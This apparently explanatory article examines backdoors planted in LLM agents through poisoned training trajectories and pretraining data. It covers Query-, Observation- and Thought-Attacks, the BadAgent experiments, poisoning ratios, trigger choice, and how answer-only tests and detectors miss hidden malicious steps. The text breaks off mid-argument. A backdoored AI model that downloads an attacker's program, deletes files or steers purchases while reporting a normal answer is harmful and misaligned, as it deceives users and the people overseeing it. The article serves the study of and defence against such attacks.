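# Backdoors planted in the training trajectories of language-model agents

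## How agents learn from recorded runs, and what a backdoor in them is

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, a system that generates text, to carry out tasks that take several steps. The model reads a request, picks an action such as a web search or a database query, reads the result, and continues this way until it has an answer. Developers often improve agents by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further, on records of earlier runs. Each record, called a trajectory, contains the user's request, then alternating thoughts, actions and observations, and a final answer. An observation is whatever the environment returns after an action, such as a web page, a list of search results or a tool's output.

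An attacker who writes some of the recorded runs used for training, or who trains a model and gives it away, can plant a backdoor, which is behavior the model learns and shows only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a word, topic, object or state. A compromised shopping agent might handle every request well except those for sneakers, where it always buys one brand. A buyer who tests it only on lamps and deodorant will see a normal agent.

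### One shopping run

In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) prompted a language model to write short thoughts in plain language between its actions, a form of agent loop that much later work adopts. A thought changes nothing in the outside world, but it adds text to the record that the model reads when it decides what to do next.

One of their worked examples is a shopping task in a simulated store. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) had built the store for *WebShop* from 1.18 million real Amazon products and collected 12,087 written shopping instructions from crowd workers. In the example, the user wants a 3-ounce bottle of bright citrus deodorant for sensitive skin, for less than 50 dollars. The agent searches for those words. The observation is a results page with 50 hits, the first three priced between 11 and 16 dollars. The agent then writes a thought saying that the first two items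 fit and that it can check the first. It clicks on that item and gets a product page with a choice of scents and sizes. In a second thought, it picks out the scent and size that match the request. It clicks on both, then on the buy button.

The first thought is slightly wrong, because it describes both items as bright citrus and the second is ginger. People wrote this run for the model to imitate, and the purchase was still correct. Nothing in the loop checks a thought against the facts, so thoughts may not be reliable evidence of why an agent acted.

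At the end the store scores the purchase between 0 and 1. It counts the requested attributes and options that the product has, adds one if the price is within the limit, and divides by the number of requirements. A further factor lowers the score if the product is the wrong type. With two required attributes, one option and a price limit, a product of the right type that misses one requirement scores 3/4. The score depends only on the product, so an agent that compared twenty items gets the same score as one that bought the same product because it was the first acceptable one it found.

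Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, wrote the loop as a formula:

$$ta_i \sim \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\ ta_{<i},\ o_{<i}), \qquad o_i = O(ta_i)$$

Here $q$ is the user's request, $ta_i$ is the thought and action at step $i$ together, and $o_i$ is the observation that follows. $ta_{<i}$ and $o_{<i}$ are all the earlier thoughts, actions and observations. A model with weights $\theta$ (the numbers that training adjusts) draws each step from $\pi_\theta$, the probabilities it gives to the possible next steps. $O$ is the environment. The last term, $ta_N$, contains the final answer. In the deodorant run, $ta_1$ is the search and $o_1$ is the results page.

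Each step depends on everything before it, so text the agent reads on a web page at one step can affect what it does at the next. In an agent with no separate memory, only the model's parameters $\theta$ carry over from one run to another.

### Training on other people's trajectories

Fine-tuning on trajectories changes $\theta$ so that the model becomes more likely to produce the recorded thoughts and actions. For a set $D$ of records, training looks for the weights that give

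$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{D}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\ ta_{<i},\ o_{<i})\right]$$

Developers usually compute the training error only on the model's own output, so the observations serve only as context and the model does not learn to predict them.

The attack is simple because this objective does not account for whether a recorded action was wise or whom it served. A poisoned trajectory is a training trajectory that pairs a trigger with the behavior the attacker wants. If $D$ contains some of these, the procedure that teaches the model to shop also teaches it the pairing. Yang and colleagues needed only ordinary fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and poisoned records.

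Developers use trajectories recorded by others mainly because good ones are expensive to make. In *AgentTuning*, a project of Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023) aimed to close the gap between open and commercial models on agent tasks. They recorded runs of GPT-4, a commercial model from OpenAI, doing the tasks. From 35,341 instructions they kept 1,866 trajectories, about 5%. For most tasks they kept a run only if it earned a full score. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 1.96 on the training tasks after learning from the filtered set, compared with 1.34 after learning from the unfiltered one. Because of their limited budget, they used a cheaper model for part of the web-navigation work.

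The result, AgentInstruct, is one of the two datasets behind most of the early backdoor experiments on agents. It covers six tasks: household chores in a text game, shopping in WebShop, website navigation, questions over a knowledge graph, operating-system commands and database queries. WebShop accounts for 351 of the 1,866 trajectories. The team released the data along with models trained on it, the largest of which was comparable to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on agent tasks it had not seen in training. The team filtered runs by their final score, which was a sensible test of competence, but a run could pass even if it reached a good result by steps the user would not have wanted.

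The other dataset is ToolBench, which Qin, Liang and colleagues built for tool use in *ToolLLM* (2023). They gathered 16,464 APIs (interfaces through which one program calls another's service) from an online marketplace. OpenAI's ChatGPT then wrote requests that needed those services and searched for a sequence of calls that satisfied each one. The team fine-tuned LLaMA, Meta's openly available model, on the resulting 126,486 pairs of request and solution. Reading all the pairs at a minute each would take one person about a year of full-time work.

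Many developers now train agents on recorded runs. *AgentBank* (2024), itself a collection of more than 50,000 trajectories, describes a line of projects that train an open model on the runs of a strong commercial one. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (2025) names eight such datasets, among them Agent-FLAN with 24,703 trajectories. Developers also outsource data labeling or download public datasets to save money, as Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023) point out in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*. Many start from someone else's model. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *BadAgent*, consider two victims of a poisoned release, one who uses the downloaded weights as they are and one who fine-tunes them first. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, consider poisoned records, poisoned base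 models and a third route, in which an attacker tampers with the environment where developers collect their data.

### How researchers measure an attack

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test runs containing the trigger in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. A clean agent can score above zero because it may sometimes pick the attacker's favored brand for good reasons. In one of their shopping tests, Yang and colleagues measured an ASR of 9% for a model with no backdoor.

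In tests of a detector, the ASR counts only the triggered runs in which the behavior occurs and the detector misses it. If the attack works in 80 runs out of 100 and the detector catches 60 of those, the ASR falls to 20%. A detector that flags everything would bring the ASR to zero, so the ASR has to be read alongside the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless runs or samples that the detector flags. Yang and colleagues call this the false rejection rate and set their detector to 5%. At that rate, it would flag about 93 of AgentInstruct's 1,866 harmless trajectories.

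The size of an attack has two measures as well. The absolute poisoning ratio is the number of poisoned samples as a share of all training samples. The relative poisoning ratio is the same number as a share of the samples for the attacked task. In their largest shopping attacks, Yang and colleagues added 50 poisoned WebShop trajectories to AgentInstruct. That makes 351 + 50 = 401 samples for the shopping task and 1,866 + 50 = 1,916 in all:

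- relative ratio: 50 / 401 = 12.5%
- absolute ratio: 50 / 1,916 = 2.6%

The absolute and relative ratios can differ widely. Zeng and colleagues got their best results on unfamiliar tasks when only a fifth of the training mix was agent data and the rest was general conversations. If a developer followed that recipe with the poisoned set, the 50 trajectories would make up about 0.5% of the training data but still one in eight of the shopping examples. A supplier who writes every record for some task can raise the relative ratio to 100% while the absolute ratio stays small.

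ASRs from different papers are hard to compare without these ratios. Wang and colleagues poisoned half of their training data in their main experiments, nearly twenty times the 2.6% above. A developer with a suspect dataset cannot calculate either ratio, because they do not know how many of its records are poisoned.

### From street signs to agents

Research on backdoors in neural networks began with images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) warned that the cost of training was pushing users to outsource it to cloud companies or adapt models they had downloaded. To show the danger, they built a classifier for American street signs that mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign if the stop sign had a sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. Its accuracy on unmarked signs dropped by less than one percentage point, so a user who tested it on ordinary photographs would have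 accepted it. Even after the researchers retrained the network on Swedish signs, its accuracy was on average 25% lower when the sticker was present.

By 2023 researchers had moved the attack to instruction-tuned language models, which learn to follow written requests from large collections of examples, some of them open to public contributions. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, found that as few as 100 poisoned examples could make a model treat a chosen phrase as positive, even in tasks whose training data was not poisoned. With "James Bond" as the phrase, the model classified hostile sentences that mentioned him as friendly. Yan and colleagues used a topic, Joe Biden, as the trigger. Poisoning 52 examples, 0.1% of the training set, raised the share of negative answers to questions about him from 0% to 40%. Results like these have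 broadened the idea of a trigger. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, treat it as a class of conditions that an input can meet, with a fixed string of characters as the simplest case.

Two Chinese groups then extended the attack to agents in 2024. Yang and colleagues, at Renmin University, Peking University and Tencent's research unit WeChat AI, sorted the attacks by where the trigger sits and whether the final answer changes, and named them Query-Attack, Observation-Attack and Thought-Attack. Wang and colleagues, at Zhengzhou University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, planted backdoors in agents that run operating-system commands, navigate websites and shop.

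### What sets an agent backdoor apart

Prompt injection is a different attack that can look much like a backdoor from outside. The attacker writes instructions into text that the model will read while it works, perhaps hidden on a web page, and the model follows them. Prompt injection changes $q$ or $o$ in the formula and leaves $\theta$ alone, while a backdoor is stored in $\theta$. Li and colleagues leave prompt-only attacks out of their survey of fine-tuning because those attacks update no parameters. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, also list the two as separate families of threat, and attribute injection hidden in outside content to a failure to keep instructions separate from data.

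Defenders can end an injection by removing the malicious page, but a backdoor stays through every later run until someone changes the weights. Injected text also has to contain an instruction, which a filter can look for, whereas a trigger can be a brand name in an ordinary list of search results. A backdoor attack looks more like an injection when the attacker deliberately places the trigger on a website, but the same page has no effect on a clean model. When Wang and colleagues ran their triggered tests on agents without the backdoor, the attack success rate was 0% on every task.

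A backdoor in a text-only model corrupts what a person reads. An agent has permission to use tools, so a backdoor can make it delete files, run an attacker's program or spend the user's money, possibly before anyone reads its output. An attacker can also poison any of the agent's thoughts or actions, which it produces at every step from $ta_1$ to $ta_N$, whereas a model that answers directly has only one output to corrupt. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) notes that such a backdoor may stay dormant until the agent reaches a particular stage of tool use.

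Yang and colleagues also distinguish the two kinds of backdoor by who sets them off. They say that the attacker alone knows the trigger of a traditional text backdoor and uses it mainly against whoever deployed the model, while an agent's trigger can be as common as a wish to buy sneakers, so ordinary users set it off without knowing. This contrast is too sharp, since anyone who asked Yan and colleagues' poisoned model about Joe Biden also set off its backdoor without knowing. The firmer distinction is that agents can act, so a backdoored agent can take the attacker's steps and still give the user a correct answer.

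## Triggers in the user's request and in what the environment returns

Two of the three attacks that Yang and colleagues defined change the result the user gets to one the attacker wants, such as a particular purchase or a deletion. In a Query-Attack the trigger is in the user's request, while in an Observation-Attack it is in something the environment returns, such as a page of search results. The main difference between the two is when the run stops being normal.

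### The poisoned objective

A poisoned trajectory of either kind is normal up to some step $j$ and altered from then on. With a hat over everything altered, a record for a Query-Attack has the form

$$(\hat q,\ ta_1,\ \dots,\ ta_j,\ \widehat{ta}_{j+1},\ \dots,\ \widehat{ta}_N)$$

where $\hat q$ is a request that contains the trigger. Let $h_i$ stand for everything in the run between the request and step $i$: the earlier thoughts, actions and observations. Yang and colleagues write the attacker's objective as a product of probabilities. In the sum-of-logs form of the ordinary objective, it becomes

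$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat D_q}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{j}\log \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid \hat q,\ h_i)\ +\sum_{i=j+1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(\widehat{ta}_i \mid \hat q,\ h_i)\right]$$

where $\hat D_q$ is the set of poisoned records. For an Observation-Attack the request $q$ is an ordinary one, and the trigger is in $o_j$, the last thing the agent reads before its first altered step:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat D_o}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{j}\log \pi_\theta(ta_i \mid q,\ h_i)\ +\sum_{i=j+1}^{N}\log \pi_\theta(\widehat{ta}_i \mid q,\ h_i)\right],\qquad j \geq 1$$

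In a Query-Attack, $j$ can be 0 because the agent reads the trigger before it acts. For example, a shopping agent might put the attacker's brand into its first search. But $j$ can also be larger. Yang and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to delete one file. The agent moves to the right directory and lists its contents, as it should, and then deletes everything there. Someone who checked only the opening steps of that run would find nothing wrong. In an Observation-Attack, $j$ is at least 1 because the environment returns nothing until the agent has acted.

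The observations after step $j$ also change, although the attacker does not write them. The whole attack may be one extra word, a brand name, in one search. The store then returns a page full of that brand, and every later step can be a sensible choice among the products on the page.

The training trajectories don't label the trigger word, so the model has to learn it from the contrast between poisoned and harmless trajectories. If there are too few harmless ones, the agent may misbehave all the time. If many of them contradict the poisoned ones, the backdoor may not take hold. Both effects appear in the experiments.

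### Sneakers and one brand

Yang and colleagues tested the two attacks in WebShop, the simulated store, with LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta. The attacker wanted to sell Adidas sneakers. To make the poisoned records, the team collected real WebShop requests for sneakers, had an OpenAI model write more like them, and had GPT-4 carry them out with an added instruction to favor the brand. They kept only the runs that did what the attacker wanted and scored above 0.6 on the store's own measure, so every poisoned trajectory is a fairly good purchase by that measure.

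In the Query-Attack trajectories, the agent adds the brand name to its first search and chooses from the results, so $j = 0$. In the Observation-Attack trajectories, it searches normally. If the results include the brand's sneakers, it buys a pair without considering whether another product would suit the user better. The team made 50 poisoned trajectories for each attack, added between 5 and 50 of them to AgentInstruct's 1,866 harmless ones, and fine-tuned all the model's weights on the mixture. They then gave each agent 100 new requests for sneakers.

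| Trajectories added | Relative ratio | Query-Attack ASR | Query-Attack reward | Query-Attack pass rate | Observation-Attack ASR | Observation-Attack reward | Observation-Attack pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 65.4 | 86% | 9% | 64.5 | 86% |
| 50 harmless | 0% | 0% | 61.8 | 84% | 7% | 54.8 | 86% |
| 5 poisoned | 1.4% | 37% | 49.7 | 81% | 17% | 45.2 | 82% |
| 10 poisoned | 2.8% | 51% | 64.2 | 91% | 48% | 49.8 | 94% |
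| 20 poisoned | 5.4% | 73% | 56.9 | 89% | 49% | 48.4 | 92% |
| 30 poisoned | 7.9% | 83% | 46.6 | 79% | 50% | 44.9 | 91% |
| 40 poisoned | 10.2% | 100% | 56.5 | 90% | 78% | 38.6 | 89% |
| 50 poisoned | 12.5% | 100% | 48.3 | 94% | 78% | 40.0 | 89% |

The reward is the store's average score on the sneaker requests, multiplied by 100, and the pass rate is the share of those requests that the agent completed. The agent with 50 harmless additions is a control, trained on the same sneaker requests as the most heavily poisoned agent but with honest purchases.

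With five poisoned trajectories, 0.3% of all the training data, the Query-Attack worked in 37 of 100 runs, and with 40 it worked every time. The Observation-Attack had a lower success rate at every number of poisoned trajectories. With five, its rate was 17%, which is hard to distinguish from the clean models' 7 to 9% given only 100 test requests. The rate stayed at about 50% between 10 and 30 trajectories, then rose to 78%.

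Clean models scored 0% on the Query-Attack because they have no reason to type a brand name that the user never mentioned. On the Observation-Attack, they selected the brand's sneakers 7 to 9% of the time, even though, according to the appendix, the team chose test requests for which the sneakers appeared in the search results but clean models did not select them. This probably happened because an agent does not make the same choice in every run.

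Yang and colleagues think the Observation-Attack's figures are lower because an agent finds it harder to notice and react to a trigger inside an observation than to one in the request. They did not test this explanation, and the setup suggests another. In the Query-Attack, the agent has to include one word in its first search, and the store then returns the products the attacker wants, which accomplishes most of the attack. In the Observation-Attack, the agent has to pick the brand from a mixed page, even though the other shopping records trained it to compare products.

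The team also tested whether the poisoned data damaged other skills. The clean model scored 18.0 on the knowledge-graph task. With 50 poisoned trajectories, the Query-Attack agent scored 12.2 and the Observation-Attack agent scored 17.6. The team attributes the difference to the Query-Attack changing how the agent begins a task, which also affects tasks unrelated to shopping, while the Observation-Attack leaves the first step alone. That is plausible, but the control given 50 harmless trajectories also fell, to 14.2, so much of the damage could come from adding any new shopping data.

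On 200 shopping requests that did not mention sneakers, the clean agents never bought the target brand, and the Query-Attack agents bought it at most twice, always for requests about shoes. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model represents "shoes" and "sneakers" in similar ways. If so, requests similar to the trigger can sometimes activate a backdoor, and a tester who does not know the trigger might still see a faint effect from them.

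### A broader trigger, and more harmless data

The team next widened the trigger from sneakers to many kinds of goods the brand sells, including shirts, boots and clothing in general. With 50 poisoned trajectories, the ASR fell to 68% for the Query-Attack and 61% for the Observation-Attack. Clean models scored 0% in both tests. Yang and colleagues think the ASR fell because AgentInstruct already contains harmless shopping records that mention such goods and end with other brands, which counteracts the poisoned training. The results for reward and pass rate are less useful because the two tables list the same values for both attacks, 36.99 and 80%, and one pair may be a copying error.

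Attackers seem to face a tradeoff in choosing how broad to make a trigger. A narrow trigger that never appears in the harmless data has no honest examples to counteract it. A broad trigger reaches more victims, but it has to overcome every honest example on the same subject, so the attacker needs more poisoned records or must accept a lower success rate. Developers may also be able to weaken an unknown backdoor by adding trustworthy records on the subject it covers, but to do so deliberately they would need to know the subject.

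Harmless data on unrelated subjects weakens the attacks much less. Yang and colleagues added about 3,800 general conversations to the training set, which cut the absolute poisoning ratio from 2.6% to 0.9% and left the relative ratio at 12.5%. The Query-Attack's ASR was 99%, while the Observation-Attack's fell from 78% to 64%. The team concludes that a larger and more varied training set barely affects the attacks, which is right for the Query-Attack but too strong for the Observation-Attack. In the same test, the poisoned agents scored 9 to 10 points lower than the clean one on shopping requests without the trigger (44.3 and 43.6, against 53.4). There was no such drop with the smaller training set, so it is unclear how much of it the poison caused.

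### What the user loses

With 50 poisoned trajectories, the reward on sneaker requests was 48.3 for the Query-Attack, compared with 61.8 for the control, and 40.0 for the Observation-Attack, compared with 54.8 for the control. The pass rate did not fall in the same way, ranging from 79% to 94% across all the poisoned agents and from 84% to 86% across the controls.

Yang and colleagues give two reasons for the fall in reward. If none of the brand's sneakers has the color or size the user asked for, the agent may click back and forth between products until it runs out of turns. The best product from one brand is also often worse than the best product in the store. The second reason probably accounts for most of the loss, because the agent still completed most requests, which it can't do if it runs out of turns.

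A developer who tracks only whether tasks are completed would miss the attack. Tracking the reward would reveal it only if sneaker requests were examined separately, because the average over other shopping requests hardly changed. Even then, the reward is a noisy signal. The Query-Attack agent with 10 poisoned trajectories scored 64.2, better than the control, although half of its runs did what the attacker wanted. In the Observation-Attack test, adding 50 harmless trajectories lowered the control's score by almost ten points.

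Counting brands would be a more sensitive test than averaging scores. If a clean agent picks a given brand in about 9% of sneaker requests, it will pick that brand three times in a row less than once in a thousand tries, while a backdoored agent with an attack success rate of 100% will do so every time. A tester who asked for sneakers three or four times and noticed the brand would therefore have good grounds for suspicion, but would first have to pick sneakers out of everything the store sells.

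### BadAgent: triggers that the attacker plants

*BadAgent*, by Wang and colleagues, divides its attacks by how the trigger reaches the agent. In an active attack, the attacker types the trigger into a deployed agent. This requires access to the agent, which the public has when, for example, a company offers it as an online assistant. In a passive attack, the attacker places the trigger somewhere the agent will look, such as a website, and waits for the agent to read it.

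The experiments covered three tasks from AgentInstruct. The attack on the operating-system task was active. Its trigger was a short conversational phrase at the end of a command, and the agent responded by downloading and running the attacker's program. The agent then did what the user had asked, which makes this attack close to a Thought-Attack, the kind that leaves the final answer correct. The other two attacks were passive. On the web-navigation task, the trigger was a button that was in the page's code but invisible to people, and the agent clicked it. The button did nothing in this experiment, so the agent could get stuck clicking it repeatedly. On the shopping task, the trigger was a special product in the search results, which the agent bought instead of what the user wanted.

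Wang and colleagues were demonstrating that a trigger works, and they made little effort to disguise the attacks. In their shopping example, the user wants a phone earpiece for less than $130 and the agent buys an item priced at $10,000. In the examples for the other two tasks, the agent's recorded thought gives the trigger as the reason for the extra step. Anyone who read the log would notice this immediately, although an attacker could easily write a more innocent thought.

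The team used three models: ChatGLM3-6B, a general model with 6 billion parameters, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of AgentLM, an agent model that Zeng and colleagues had trained on AgentInstruct. They planted each backdoor twice, once with AdaLoRA and once with QLoRA. Both fine-tuning methods save memory by training a small number of added weights and leaving the original weights unchanged. AdaLoRA also decides during training how to divide the added weights among the model's layers, while QLoRA stores the original model at reduced precision. One graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory was enough, and the longest training run took about eight hours. The table gives the ASR for AdaLoRA and then for QLoRA.

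| Model | Operating system | Web shopping | Web navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B | 85.0% / 100.0% | 100.0% / 100.0% | 100.0% / 100.0% |
| AgentLM-7B | 85.0% / 100.0% | 94.4% / 97.2% | 100.0% / 91.4% |
| AgentLM-13B | 90.0% / 95.0% | 97.2% / 94.4% | 100.0% / 100.0% |

All 18 figures are at least 85%, and no agent carried out the attacker's action without the trigger. The passive attacks, with triggers in what the environment returned, did at least as well as the active one. That goes against the idea that agents are generally bad at learning triggers in observations, but the tasks here also differed, and Wang and colleagues' triggers stood out far more than a brand name on a page of sneakers.

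The team also measured the share of correct steps each agent took, not counting the attacker's steps. On runs without the trigger, the poisoned agents mostly took nearly as many of them as the original agents. The largest gap on the shopping task was for ChatGLM3-6B with AdaLoRA, which took 86.4% of the correct steps, down from 100% before the attack. With QLoRA, the same model took 99.1%.

### How much poison, and how many tests

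Wang and colleagues poisoned half of their fine-tuning data, which amounted to at most 500 poisoned samples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably interprets the result as showing that the attack needs few samples, not that it works when poisoned samples are a tiny share of a large dataset.

Whether poisoning half the training data is realistic depends on who does the training. An attacker who trains a model and gives it away can poison as much of the data as they like, because nobody else sees it. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reuses both teams' attacks at the same 50% and defends the figure on these grounds. An attacker who only contributes records to someone else's dataset would struggle to supply half of it, so Yang and colleagues' experiment, with ratios of 1.4% to 12.5% for the attacked task, is a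 better guide to that case.

Wang and colleagues did try smaller amounts on ChatGLM3-6B. The table again gives the ASR for AdaLoRA and then QLoRA.

| Poison, as the team labels it | Operating system | Web shopping | Web navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.0% / 100.0% | 100.0% / 100.0% | 100.0% / 100.0% |
| 60% | 70.0% / 100.0% | 94.4% / 97.2% | 100.0% / 100.0% |
| 20% | 35.0% / 100.0% | 86.1% / 100.0% | 91.2% / 100.0% |

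The amount of poison made almost no difference with QLoRA, but with AdaLoRA the attack success rate on the operating-system task fell from 85% to 35%. The same poisoned data can therefore produce a backdoor that works every time or about a third of the time, depending on the fine-tuning method, a choice unrelated to security. An attacker who trains the model can choose the method, while one who only supplies data depends on the developer's choice.

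The original labels may give the number of poisoned samples as a percentage of the clean ones. The results labelled 100% are identical to the main results, which the team says came from data that was half poisoned. Li and colleagues, who later repeated the operating-system attack, used 156 clean samples in both of their versions, with 156 poisoned samples in one and 31, about a fifth as many, in the other. If so, 100%, 60% and 20% mean that poison made up about 50%, 38% and 17% of the training data.

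The test sets were small. Every ASR on the operating-system task is a multiple of five, which suggests about twenty test cases. Li and colleagues' sample counts also fit this number. If their 156 trajectories are 80% of the task's data, as in the original split, the 10% for testing is about twenty. The shopping scores similarly fit 36 cases, about a tenth of AgentInstruct's 351 shopping trajectories. Wang and colleagues describe their figures as averages over five runs, but averaging five differing runs over twenty cases would usually give some scores between the multiples of five. Either the runs agreed almost exactly or the averages hid less variation than that description suggests.

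With twenty cases, 85% means 17 successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 64% to 95%. For the 35%, the range is about 18% to 57%. The gap between the two is large enough to be real, but the exact rates are very uncertain. The zeros are also weak evidence, because an agent that misbehaved in 10% of its ordinary runs would still have about a one-in-eight chance of showing no misbehavior in twenty clean tests. Yang and colleagues' test on 200 ordinary requests is much better evidence that a backdoor can stay dormant.

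### When the backdoor fires without its trigger

Li and colleagues repeated the operating-system attack on five smaller models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They could not plant the backdoor by training only added weights, so they fine-tuned all the weights. They also used a simpler test than a full run, generating only one step and searching it for signs of the attacker's program.

| Model | ASR, 50% poison | Fires without trigger, 50% poison | ASR, 16.6% poison | Fires without trigger, 16.6% poison |
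|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 100% | 5% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama-3B | 100% | 100% | 20% | 15% |
| Llama-3B-Instruct | 100% | 85% | 70% | 35% |
| Qwen-4B | 100% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen-4B-Instruct | 100% | 100% | 15% | 0% |

With half the data poisoned, every model did what the attacker wanted whenever the trigger was present, but four of the five usually did it when the trigger was absent too. Those four barely count as backdoored, since testing would quickly expose an agent that downloads a suspicious program in most of its ordinary runs. With less poisoned data, the models misfired less often without the trigger, but the attack also succeeded less often with it, and in Qwen-4B it stopped working entirely. Only Llama-1B combined a high ASR, 90%, with no firing on clean requests. These scores also move in steps of five points, so the test sets were probably as small as in the original experiment.

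Li and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning all the weights taught the larger models to take the harmful action whether or not the trigger was present. But Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights, and their agents bought the attacker's brand in no more than 1% of ordinary shopping requests. The training mixture is a likelier cause. The reproduction used 312 samples of a single task, half of them poisoned, while Yang and colleagues mixed 50 poisoned trajectories with 1,866 harmless ones from six tasks. A model is less likely to learn to link the harmful action to a particular phrase when half its examples contain that action. No one has tested the two explanations against each other.

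A score for completing the task does not measure what else the agent did. In Li and colleagues' tests, every model scored 100% for following instructions on clean requests, including the two that ran the attacker's program on every one of those requests.

### Who sets the backdoor off

The two 2024 teams assumed different people would trigger the backdoor. In Wang and colleagues' attacks, the attacker triggers it with an unusual string, either typed in or left on a page. In Yang and colleagues' attacks, an ordinary user triggers it by using an ordinary word, which the team considers worse for society.

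Testers need to search for rare strings and common-word triggers in different ways. Ordinary tests will almost never contain a planted string, however many are run, because the attacker chose it for its rarity, but a filter may spot it because it is odd. Ordinary tests may well contain a common trigger word, and the agent then misbehaves openly, but each purchase looks like a matter of taste. Filters for strange text don't help with common words either. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* reports a check with a tool that ranks words by how much they disturb a sentence. The tool ranked a nonsense trigger first and everyday triggers such as "update" about twenty places down on average.

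A common trigger also prevents the attacker from choosing the moment or the victim, and every time a user sets off the backdoor, somebody might notice. Such a trigger suits a scheme that earns a little from each of many purchases, but someone who wants to break into one company's servers would prefer a trigger that occurs only there.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, compared the two kinds of trigger. Their attack enters earlier than the others, during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The attacker puts documents on the web, and a developer takes them in while collecting web text. The team trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text), 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned the models into command-line agents using only clean data. One trigger was a string of rare punctuation marks, which an attacker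 would have to plant in something the agent reads, such as a log or a support ticket. The other was any file path containing the name of Anthropic, the AI company where several of the researchers work. Such a path would come from the user's own request.

In the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, the rare string succeeded on 10.5% of test requests and the ordinary path on 92.7%. This measure is much more lenient than the ASRs above, because the team ran each request 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the attacker's command at least once. An agent that issued the command in only 8% of runs on every request would score about 93%. Still, the gap between the triggers is wide, and it appeared at every model size. With 0.6 billion parameters, the rare string succeeded on 2.1% of requests and the ordinary path on 13.1%.

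The position of the trigger does not seem to explain the gap. When the researchers inserted the rare string at a random point in the task, instead of inside a log or ticket, the result was 12.5%. The gap may exist because the path is part of what the user wants done, so the model has to attend to it, while it can safely ignore a row of punctuation. The experiment did not isolate this effect. It also used poisoned documents rather than poisoned trajectories, and the documents that worked stated the rule in ordinary prose. When Hu and colleagues planted imitation conversations that showed the behavior, which is closer to training on recorded runs, the ordinary path succeeded on only 3.2% of requests and the rare string on none.

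The ordinary trigger was also broader than the strings in the poisoned documents. Partway through the later training, paths the model had never seen worked about as well as paths it had seen (92.0% against 92.2%). Yang and colleagues' agents had shown a weaker form of this, sometimes reacting to shoes as well as sneakers. Searching the training data for one exact string may therefore miss most of what will set off the agent.

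A path like this would appear routinely on machines at the company it names and seldom anywhere else. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the poisoned models issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. Such a trigger gives the attacker much of the precision of a planted string, but the attacker doesn't have to plant it, because the victim's own staff supply it. Another developer testing the same model on other machines would probably never see the backdoor.

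## Malicious steps behind a correct final answer

The sneaker attacks left shoppers with worse purchases, and the store's own score partly reflected the loss. A Thought-Attack changes the agent's steps but not the result. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a user who wants black sneakers in size 10 for less than $170. The clean agent searches Amazon, finds a suitable Puma pair and buys it. The backdoored agent searches eBay, because the attacker trained it to use that tool, and buys the same pair.

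The eBay search stands in for any tool that an attacker runs or profits from. The shopper still gets a correct answer, but the tool's operator receives the request and can store it, sell it or charge for it.

### An objective that spares the last step

A poisoned trajectory for this attack has the form

$$(q,\ \widehat{ta}_1,\ \dots,\ \widehat{ta}_{N-1},\ ta_N)$$

where the hats again mark altered steps. Let $\hat h_i$ be the history before step $i$ when that history contains altered steps. In the sum-of-logs form, the attacker's objective is

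$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\hat D_t}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\log \pi_\theta(\widehat{ta}_i \mid q,\ \hat h_i)\ +\ \log \pi_\theta(ta_N \mid q,\ \hat h_N)\right]$$

where $\hat D_t$ is the set of poisoned records. Steps 1 to $N-1$ are the attacker's, and the last step is the ordinary final answer. Yang and colleagues add that the notation is a simplification, since an attacker may alter only some of the earlier steps. The request $q$ has no hat, but there is still a trigger. In their experiment it is the subject of the request, so the attacker can use a normal request without editing it.

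The last term keeps the answer accurate and also trains the model to write an ordinary answer immediately after a history that contains the attacker's steps. A clean model that found an unexplained download in its own history might mention it to the user, but a model trained on this objective learns to give the ordinary answer without mentioning it.

Yang and colleagues expect a Thought-Attack to be harder to detect than their other two attacks because it changes neither the observations nor the output. But in their own formula the observations also have hats, which mark them as changed. A different tool returns a different reply, so the record of a poisoned run can differ from a clean one on almost every line except the final answer.

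### What a score on the answer can measure

Suppose a test gives each run a score $R$ that depends only on the request and the final answer. Take a clean run and a poisoned run that answer the same request in the same way. Then

$$R(q,\ ta_1, \dots, ta_{N-1},\ ta_N)\ =\ r(q,\ ta_N)\ =\ R(q,\ \widehat{ta}_1, \dots, \widehat{ta}_{N-1},\ ta_N)$$

where $r$ is the same score written with only the two things it depends on. The altered steps drop out. This holds for every request, so a longer test doesn't help, and neither does a harder one.

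A detector that reads only requests and answers has the same problem. If the backdoored agent's answers follow the same distribution as a clean agent's, then

$$P(\text{flag} \mid \text{backdoored}) = P(\text{flag} \mid \text{clean})$$

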